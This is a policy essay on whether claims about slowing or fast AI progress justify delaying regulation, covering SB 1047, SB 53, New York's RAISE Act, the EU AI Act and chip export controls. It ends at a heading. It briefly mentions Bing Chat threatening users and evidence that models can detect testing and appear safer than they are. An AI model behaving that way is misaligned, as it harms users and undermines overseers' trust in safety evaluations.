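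- If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred the developer from releasing it.
- From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, as the digest published by CalMatters sets out.

The bill's supporters also thought much of the danger lay in the future. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote of severe risks from "the next generation of AI". They called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it did not require a licence. Both sides could agree that the worst capabilities had not arrived, but they disagreed about how soon they might come and whether the law should be in place first.

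### Who meant what

Most of the bill's prominent opponents did not claim that progress was slowing. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said that there were no standardised tests to confirm a model's ability to cause critical harm, and that the federal guidance the bill told companies to follow did not exist. She therefore called the rules "premature" and asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

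This is a serious objection, mainly about testing. A company can't know whether it has obeyed a law if the law refers to standards that nobody has written. But Lofgren also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and her objection about testing weakens that point. If researchers lack good tests for dangerous capabilities, their failure to find strong evidence of danger is not very reassuring.

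Newsom's veto came closer to denying a slowdown. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which he thought the bill lacked. He also objected that the bill regulated models by size, though smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

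In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that these criticisms contradicted each other: the bill went too far and not far enough, and the risks were urgent but called for caution. He was partly right, because a worry about dangerous small models is a reason to broaden the law, not to delay it. But Newsom could, without contradiction, think that the risk was urgent and that this bill was a poor way to deal with it.

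In a letter of August 6, 2024, the National Venture Capital Association argued that the burden of compliance would fall hardest on young companies with small teams and drive them out of the state (NVCA, 2024). Its own figures weaken this argument. More than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each, so a typical startup could not have paid for a training run covered by the bill.

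Startups could still have suffered indirectly, since many build on models that larger companies release openly. In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition argued that liability for other people's misuse would make such releases impossible. Lofgren shared this worry. The worry would apply equally to a mature industry and a young one, so it is not about timing.

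The NVCA letter also seems to have relied on an old draft. It quoted a requirement to rule out hazardous capabilities and said a new regulator would be part of the state's Department of Technology. Three weeks before the letter, Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, had reported that the regulator would be in a different agency. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed removing the "limited duty exemption", under which developers certified their models as safe, according to the committee's analysis. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed several provisions, including how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe.

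Eight organisations went further in an August 27 letter, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". Of all the letters, this one comes closest to a claim that AI capabilities are limited. But the research doesn't show that the harms are theoretical, because someone who uses a model to help design a weapon or attack a power grid supplies the goal and the persistence, and doesn't need a model that learns new skills by itself.

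An earlier letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, argued almost the reverse. It objected that computing costs fall so quickly that a competitor might train a similar model six months later and escape regulation altogether. This is a good criticism of a fixed cost threshold, but it assumes the technology is changing fast.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, combined the two ideas in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024). He called generative AI "super early" and fears about its safety largely "science fiction", yet predicted that more efficient models would soon make the threshold obsolete. A technology can be both young and fast-moving. But Midha concluded that the threshold would soon catch many more developers, whereas greater efficiency would let equally capable models stay below it. Cheaper chips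 would push more models past 10^26 operations, but those costing less than $100 million would still be exempt. The firm repeated its opposition in a letter of August 2, a16z (2024).

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based his case on the pace of progress. He told the *Financial Times* on October 19, 2023 that AI had less learning capacity than a cat and that regulating research was "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Gizmodo reported that he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. On July 12, 2024 he posted on X that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI", a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), but that objection was about the bill's effect on open source AI rather than the pace of progress.

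LeCun made his clearest statement about pace on September 11, after more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had urged Newsom to sign the bill. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported his reply that many supporters were naive about "how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and overestimated their employers' ability to make fast progress. A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted another of his posts, which Econlib's *Is AI Dumber Than a Cat* relays. In it he argued that researchers needed some hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat before rushing to control systems much smarter than people.

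LeCun's argument works only if a system must have broad, human-like intelligence to be dangerous enough to justify the law. His comparison with cats is about general intelligence, but a model could fall well short of a cat's understanding of the physical world and still provide a great deal of information about viruses. The comparison with jets is more persuasive, because nobody can write good engineering rules for a machine whose design is unknown. That is a reason to put off detailed design rules, but it isn't an argument against requiring companies to test the models they already have.

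People who expected fast progress also called the bill premature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that it came too early, Goldman reported. He said the industry should first agree on "responsible scaling policies", under which companies add safeguards as their models become more capable. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, according to Fortune (2024).

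### When is it worth waiting?

Waiting helps if a legislature will learn something in the meantime that could change its decision, but people may come to harm while there is no law. Passing a law early is less risky if legislators can easily repeal it should it turn out to be unnecessary.

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose there is a 20% chance that frontier models pose the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, and an 80% chance that they are harmless. A law would cost $100 million a year either way. It would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year if the models are dangerous, and none if they are harmless. The legislature is planning for ten years and may learn after two which case is true.

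While the legislature is uncertain, the law's average benefit is

0.2 × $1,000 million − $100 million = $100 million a year

Once the legislature knows the truth, it needs the law only if the models are dangerous, so the average benefit rises to

0.2 × ($1,000 million − $100 million) = $180 million a year

| Choice | First two years | Next eight years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law now and never repeal it | $200 million | $800 million | $1,000 million |
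| Wait, learn the truth, pass the law only if needed | $0 | $1,440 million | $1,440 million |
| Wait, learn nothing, pass the law anyway | $0 | $800 million | $800 million |
| Pass the law now, learn the truth, repeal it if unneeded | $200 million | $1,440 million | $1,640 million |

Waiting two years beats a permanent law by $440 million, because it avoids eight years of pointless compliance if the models turn out to be harmless. But it does worse than a law that the legislature can repeal. If nobody learns anything during the two years, waiting is the worst choice in the table.

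Suppose the sceptics are right that progress is slow and no dangerous model can appear in the first two years. A law passed now would cost $200 million over those two years and bring no benefit. Passing it now and repealing it if it isn't needed would then be worth $1,240 million, while waiting to learn the truth would be the best choice, at $1,440 million. Slower progress is therefore a sound reason to delay, but only if the legislature uses the time to learn.

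It also assumes that a law takes effect as soon as legislators see the need for it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in 2025, but the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the example, each year of delay would cost $180 million. Averaging also obscures the difference between a steady yearly loss and a single catastrophe, and a legislature might reasonably pay extra to avoid the catastrophe.

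Repeal is harder to judge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned at the time of the veto, uses the early internet to show that initial design decisions can persist after their risks become clear, and argues that safety should therefore be built in early. But a badly drafted law can persist too, as opponents of new AI agencies have warned.

### Learning by regulating

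In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge the idea that evidence will emerge on its own while a legislature waits. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

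Companies hold much of that evidence and often have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help someone sue the company. A company that follows such advice will have less evidence to disclose if a legislature later asks for it.

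They propose 15 measures, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

In the invented example, suppose a disclosure law costs $10 million a year and the legislature would learn nothing without it. Two years of disclosure followed by an informed decision is worth $1,420 million, compared with $800 million for waiting without disclosure. The $1,420 million figure is the same if no dangerous model can appear in those two years, because the law is not meant to prevent harm during them. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore still have good reason to support it. But if published research would have settled the question anyway, the law wastes $20 million.

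SB 1047 had both kinds of rule: testing and audits, which would have produced evidence, and a substantive ban on releasing dangerous models. The argument from Casper and colleagues therefore supports only the testing and audits. They also defend compute thresholds for process rules, arguing that a company covered by mistake would only have to do some extra paperwork, a burden they call "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI.

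That may be too quick, since an audit requirement, for instance, needs auditors. In drafting SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, California legislators initially postponed its audits until 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Casper and colleagues also consider the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work.

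Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. They set a passage from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress beside 1965 testimony against tobacco regulation and invite readers to guess which is which. Similar wording doesn't show that the motives were similar or the evidence equally strong. They also criticise an article whose 17 authors wanted a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy", and point out that five of them had undisclosed ties to companies. Yet five of the 17, including Fei-Fei Li and Rishi Bommasani, went on to help write the California report, which recommended greater transparency, so at least some of those who asked for more evidence also supported rules that would produce it.

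Lawmakers can also avoid acting too early by writing a conditional rule. The law names a dangerous capability and requires developers to test for it, but the expensive duties begin only when a model has it. SB 1047's release ban worked roughly like this, although the bill's security, shutdown and audit requirements applied to every covered model. Anyone confident that models will never become dangerous should expect a conditional rule to cost little more than the testing.

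Some companies already use conditional rules of their own. The California report notes that Anthropic's policy in February 2025 required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May, the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed.

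Anthropic acted on doubt, without a clear test result, and a legislature writing a conditional rule has to decide whether doubt is enough to trigger it. Requiring proof may delay the safeguards until it is too late, but accepting doubt may impose expensive duties well before the danger exists. The California report also cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make them look safer than they are. Conditional rules therefore deal well with the objection that dangerous capabilities don't exist yet, but they depend on the kind of testing that Lofgren considered immature.

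### After the veto

The California report appeared on June 17, 2025, less than nine months after the veto. Li, one of its three leaders, had opposed SB 1047, and the report took no position on any bill. The report found that capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the veto. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

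These were largely the companies' own judgments, and outperforming virologists is far from building a weapon. But it had become much harder to call the dangers purely theoretical. SB 1047 would not have fully applied until its annual audits began in January 2026, and by then companies were already reporting the kinds of capability it was meant to address. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests in 2026 weakened the objection further. Legislators who had waited for the capability to appear would have had little time left to write a law.

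The objection about testing has held up better. The California report calls evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" and says there are no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. That factual assessment is close to Lofgren's. But the report calls for policy that generates better evidence, and argues that evidence should include predictions as well as observed harm, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without seeing one explode. Testing was still difficult in 2026, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. If legislators must wait for testing to mature, they may have to wait as long as models keep changing.

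SB 53 became law in 2025 and followed much of the report's advice. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue threshold largely addresses the complaint about startups. Developers must publish information about each new model, and large ones must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

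The law kept incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its annual audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for future regulation. This approach is close to what Casper and colleagues had recommended.

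Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for singling out the largest models, yet he later signed a law that also singles them out. The two decisions are compatible if he thought a rough threshold was acceptable for requiring disclosure but not for banning a model's release, although his veto message did not make that distinction.

Some opponents of SB 1047 also opposed SB 53, its much weaker successor. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic in support of SB 53 and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress against it, though it warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after recent amendments. Both opponents had signed the 2024 letter calling the harms theoretical. Immature testing alone seems unlikely to explain opposition to a law that mainly requires companies to publish what they already do, so both groups probably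 had other objections, such as cost or a dislike of state-level rules.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul's stated objection to the RAISE Act was that it was vague, not that it came too early. When she signed it in December 2025, she wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Legislators can fix vague drafting without waiting for scientists to develop better tests. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul had first proposed a complete rewrite, and that legislative leaders had won back some of what it removed.

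The version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this version uses California's definition of covered models instead of the original test, which combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs.

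But New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The office can change requirements as testing improves, without a new law each time. California's legislators proposed a similar power in 2024 in SB 1047, which would have let its regulator update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

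## How have claims about the pace of AI been used in the European Union?

The European Union faced the question of timing before California did. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, and the first text had no provisions on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted the act to cover the models too, and in June 2023 it added duties for all "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that can serve many purposes.

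By the autumn, negotiators for the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were moving towards a two-tier compromise in which all developers would have some duties and developers of the most powerful models would have more. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the stricter tier would mainly have affected companies from outside Europe. On November 9, France, Germany and Italy turned against regulating foundation models at all. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that day's meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

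### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

On November 18 the three governments circulated a joint paper. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) accepts that AI needs comprehensive regulation. But it opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. The reasoning runs as follows:

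1. The risks of AI come from how people apply it, not from the technology itself.
2. Nobody has tried out binding rules for foundation models, and unnecessary burdens would hinder European innovation.
3. Europe wants its own companies to emerge in a global race.
4. Governments should therefore start with codes of conduct, observe how developers behave and consider penalties only later.

The compulsory part was a "model card" for every foundation model, with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the model's limits and the results of bias and security tests. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches.

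Model cards would have given legislators some evidence while they waited, much as Casper and colleagues later recommended. But the penalties were only for poor disclosure, so a developer could have published a full and honest card for a dangerous model without risking a fine.

The paper doesn't claim that AI progress was slowing or about to stop. It refers to an "AI revolution" and recommends technical standards partly because they can adapt to future developments. It calls regulation premature because of competitiveness and uncertainty about untried rules, and neither reason depends on slow progress. A plateau would even have weakened the third step. If the leading companies had stopped improving, European ones could have caught up at their own speed. While the leaders keep improving, every delay puts European companies further behind.

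The closest thing to a claim that AI was slowing in those weeks was LeCun's comparison of AI with a cat, which the three governments did not repeat. Businesses that opposed the Parliament's version of the act also based their case on competitiveness. *Open Letter EU AI Act*, which many of their executives signed, said Europe's future depended on joining the "technological avant-garde", especially in generative AI. This argument suggests that the signatories did not expect the technology to stall.

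Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, put the paper's first step most bluntly when he said that Europe had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to compete in the top league, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. That step has not held up well. It works for recruitment software, where most of the risk depends on what an employer does with it, but less well for computer intrusion. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network in 2026 were general-purpose products, so they had the ability before anyone had built an application for it.

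### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted

Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' change of position to pressure from AI companies in their own countries, and names the French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Both feared that strict rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese rivals just as they were catching up. Aleph Alpha had recently secured a funding commitment of $500 million. The joint paper names no companies, and Taylor Wessing doesn't document who lobbied whom. Its account is plausible because the governments' arguments closely matched the companies' interests, but a government can also want a national AI industry without being lobbied.

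Smaller companies opposed the system even though its stricter tier was aimed at larger ones. One explanation, reported by The Decoder, is that the governments thought customers might trust European providers less if only the big American ones had to follow binding rules. This treats regulation as something that helps a company sell, which is in tension with the complaint that rules are a burden, though both could be true. The three governments responded by asking every company for the same modest disclosure.

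The Parliament wanted the law itself to set the duties for foundation models. Another option was to leave these models out of the text and hand them to a future AI body. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, who said this might break the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario".

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

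On November 19, the day after the joint paper, the Commission offered a compromise. It kept the two tiers but softened them, and borrowed the idea of model cards and codes of practice. Extra requirements would apply to models that posed a "systemic risk", which the Commission proposed to identify at first by the computing power used to train them. Negotiators reached a final agreement in December.

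Under the final act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models. Developers above the threshold must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act includes the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, which companies can follow to show that they comply. It also includes the two tiers of rules that the three countries opposed and, against their wishes, lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models.

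A common rule of thumb shows what the number means. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens.

Suppose a company's largest run uses a tenth of this fixed threshold. If its runs grow fivefold each year, the recent rate at the frontier, the company will cross the threshold in about 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 years). If they double each year, it will take about three years and four months, and if they stop growing, it will never cross. So even a company well below the threshold in 2023 had reason to care about the stricter tier if it expected to keep scaling up.

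The negotiators allowed for the threshold being too high or too low. The Commission can change it without a new law and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A company whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The threshold therefore doesn't commit the EU to any forecast of AI progress. Fewer models would cross it if progress slowed because larger training runs were no longer worthwhile, and the Commission could lower it if smaller models became more dangerous.

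### Human reasoning "already next year"

In 2025 the sides switched positions on the pace of AI. The president of the European Commission said that AI was advancing very fast, and people who wanted the AI Act enforced in full called on her to retract the claim.

In a speech on May 20, Ursula von der Leyen complained that the EU allocates 90% of its budget in advance, and gave AI as an example of why it needs more flexibility (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). During talks on the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050," she said. "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

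The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, made a freedom of information request to find out what the forecast was based on. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission eventually supplied statements by the executives Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia.

On November 10, the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, the United Kingdom and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists call the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (letter's opening reproduced in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). More than 200 people had signed within a week.

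RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that the signatories asked von der Leyen to retract her comment about AI, examine companies' marketing claims carefully, and seek impartial scientific evidence. They objected that nobody had shown human-level reasoning to be near, which is a claim about how far away it was rather than how fast AI was progressing.

### Why supporters of strict rules attacked a claim of fast progress

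Supporters of strict rules often cite fast progress too, as Bengio and Hinton did over SB 1047. But the scientists objected to this claim because they saw the Commission using similar ones to justify spending and rapid adoption. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), by two of the signatories, describes the policies they had in mind. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expected the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". In its Apply AI strategy, it told organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they made strategic decisions. The EU also wanted to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years.

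The argument they feared goes roughly like this:

1. AI will soon reason as well as people do.
2. Whoever builds and adopts it first will gain a large advantage.
3. So Europe should invest heavily and adopt AI quickly.

Shrishak and Birhane dispute the first step and then examine the spending and electricity use involved in the third. The Commission expected its generative AI project, GPT@EC, to cost about €7 million over three years. The project relied on existing cloud contracts, for which the Commission had paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024, and around Dublin their share had reached 48% in 2023.

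Shrishak told TechCentral.ie that people already faced discrimination, breaches of privacy, and psychological and environmental harm from AI. The signatories also worried that officials preparing for machines that think like people might neglect badly designed systems already in use. The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument in the United States. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* adds that the Commission both regulates and buys AI, so its staff must be able to judge sellers' claims.

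Most of these objections would hold even if von der Leyen's forecast had been right. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not its models reason like people, and a discriminatory hiring system is no less harmful because a better model exists. The scientists centred their letter on the forecast, which tied a strong case about present harms and public money to the point on which later developments were most likely to prove them wrong.

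They also gave little weight to the opposite inference, that von der Leyen's forecast could be a reason for faster enforcement of the AI Act and a tougher upper tier. She didn't say that in May 2025, but her forecast didn't rule it out.

### How well did the sentence hold up?

A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ, "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, and that planning should allow for different scenarios.

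The first part of that answer is fair. Von der Leyen said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, while MLex's summary of the letter has her saying that AI would reach it. The headline on Combs's article mentions superintelligence, and Shrishak and Birhane wrote that she had echoed claims about AGI and superintelligence, but neither term appears in her speech. The second part is much weaker than what she said. She gave a date ("Now we expect this to happen already next year"), and the spokesperson replaced it with a general remark about speed.

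The sentence also seems to compare dates for two different milestones. Surveys of AI researchers have produced dates around the middle of the century for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median in the large 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median a year before. If von der Leyen's 2050 came from such forecasts, she compared a date for complete success with a date for getting close, which makes the change look far greater than it was. The word "approach" is also so vague that almost any improvement could satisfy it.

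Her conclusion about the budget didn't depend on the forecast being right. She went on to say that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. If expert opinion can shift by decades within one budget period, it should also be easier to move money during it, and a wrong forecast would be another example of how hard innovation is to predict.

By the end of 2026, von der Leyen's statement that AI would approach human reasoning looked more accurate than its critics had expected. METR's time horizons and the AI Security Institute's tests make it hard to deny that AI had done so in programming and computer security. OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for ordinary office work were far less impressive. Arguably, von der Leyen was right in some important fields, but her wording was too vague to judge the statement right or wrong overall.

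Her evidence was still weak, because the executives had a large financial interest in being believed. The Commission should have checked their statements against independent work, such as METR's study of time horizons, published two months before the speech. That study supported the claim that progress was fast, but not the claim about human reasoning. The scientists were right to ask for better sources, though the executives' financial interest doesn't show that their claims were false.

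Von der Leyen again cited AI company executives in September 2026, this time to argue for caution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, reports that she told the Parliament the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down work on self-improving models. If the people developing the technology were of this view, she said, "then we should be too." She promised to bring the leading companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", a phrase of Amodei's. Altman had backed Amodei, so two of the three executives behind the 2025 forecast were among those calling for a deliberate slowdown.

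The scientists' objection to unverified statements from company heads applies equally to this speech. It would be inconsistent to dismiss Amodei's forecasts when they support spending but accept his warnings when they support restraint, unless other evidence supports the warnings. More such evidence was available in 2026, including the government tests and METR's assessment of research at Anthropic.

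Soares and Jahangir (2026) describe another change in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*. Von der Leyen said that Europe didn't need to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it, whereas a year earlier she had called European AI "essential" to the continent's independence. Members of the Parliament were divided. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics pointed out that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. Someone who fully accepted the case for a deliberate slowdown could share this doubt about the EU's leverage.

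### A reply to plateau claims, written for European policymakers

Claims that AI progress was slowing reached Brussels mainly through press reports in November 2024 about disappointing results from pre-training. CFG thought it was too early to conclude from these reports that progress would be slow. It pointed to progress from reasoning models and described how they could help train their successors. A model that thinks for longer gets more answers right, and developers can use those correct answers to train the next model. If this works, the extra computing a model uses to answer questions also improves later stages of training.

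CFG asked how European regulators would deal with methods that differed between companies, and whether tests designed for older models would catch dangerous abilities in new ones. It also wanted governments to fund research into more trustworthy AI. For instance, researchers might be able to read a reasoning model's intermediate steps for signs of deception, if those steps faithfully reflected what the model was doing.

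The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a longer guide published in 2025, addresses six common doubts about AI, including whether current methods are reaching fundamental limits. It grants that gains from pre-training may be slowing and that language models may lack a proper understanding of cause and effect. It answers that technologies often advance through a series of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one levels off. It also reports that OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the time had raised the best score on a test of advanced mathematics from 2% to 25%, and that the supply of data, chips and electricity seemed sufficient until at least 2030.

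The guide predicted that AI would have a transformative impact "within years rather than decades" and called on policymakers to respond with responsible action, "not reckless acceleration". It used a claim of fast progress to support preparation and oversight, whereas Shrishak and Birhane had found such claims used to support procurement and data centres.

The work of Ge and colleagues suggests that past breakthroughs don't guarantee another. The guide implies the same when it says that the main question is how quickly new methods emerge. Scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence of how soon an economy will change.

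Some of the guide's other evidence was poor. It cited a study in which scientists using AI supposedly discovered 44% more new materials. MIT, where the study's author had been a student, disowned it in May 2025 because the university had no confidence in the data. The guide also relied partly on forecasts by industry leaders, although it acknowledged that they had a motive to emphasise AI's promise and included forecasts by more independent experts. Its central prediction about capabilities has nevertheless held up, since reasoning models kept improving after pre-training gave disappointing results.

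### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's largest retreat on AI rules so far was tied to concerns about competitiveness, not to a slowdown in AI. In July 2025 the heads of 44 large European companies asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause in the AI Act. CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that they warned that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness in the global AI race. As in 2023, the companies described a race that Europe might lose.

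On November 19, nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Part of it would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

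The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It moved duties for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and delayed duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025.

Neither the Commission's stated reasons for the delay nor the reported arguments for the companies' letter include a claim that AI progress was slowing. Opponents of the delay also argued on other grounds. In the *Open letter* published by the digital rights network EDRi, 52 organisations, experts and academics defended the act as a set of "hard-won legal protections" and asked the Commission to enforce it.

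A claim that AI progress is slowing would have been a poor argument for delaying the high-risk duties. These duties depend on what a system is used for, so a recruitment tool built on an old model needs the same checks as one built on a new model. Even if AI stopped improving, the unfinished standards would still need to be completed, though they would be easier to write.

Fast progress makes the delay a bigger problem. METR's longer trend, a doubling every seven months, implies that the length of software tasks AI can handle grows about fivefold in 16 months. At the faster rate since 2024, a doubling every four months, it grows sixteenfold. These figures come from programming and similar work, so they don't apply directly to software that ranks job applicants. But they suggest that by December 2027 employers may be using quite different systems from those available to the standards' drafters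 in 2025.

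## Does a plateau justify loosening chip export controls?

Claims that AI was slowing played little part in the EU's delays, but in Washington one commentator openly used such a claim to defend loosening chip export controls. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to China. The H200 is a powerful chip for training and running AI models, though slower than Nvidia's newest. Two months later, the commentator argued in a piece published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that Trump may have been right because superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people at every mental task, no longer looked close.

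### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The same rules cover supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules and tightened them in October 2023. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

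Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8, 2025, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000 on "total processing performance", the legal measure of a chip's speed. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. China can receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers have.

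A new rule tightened the policy again in November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies remote access to computing above a total of 12 million on the same measure, or about 570 chips at the January rule's speed limit. It also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

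By then Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. It sold $2.4 billion of the chips there in the quarter ending October 25 and had no plans to ship more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason. The Chinese government had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

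### From a plateau to looser controls

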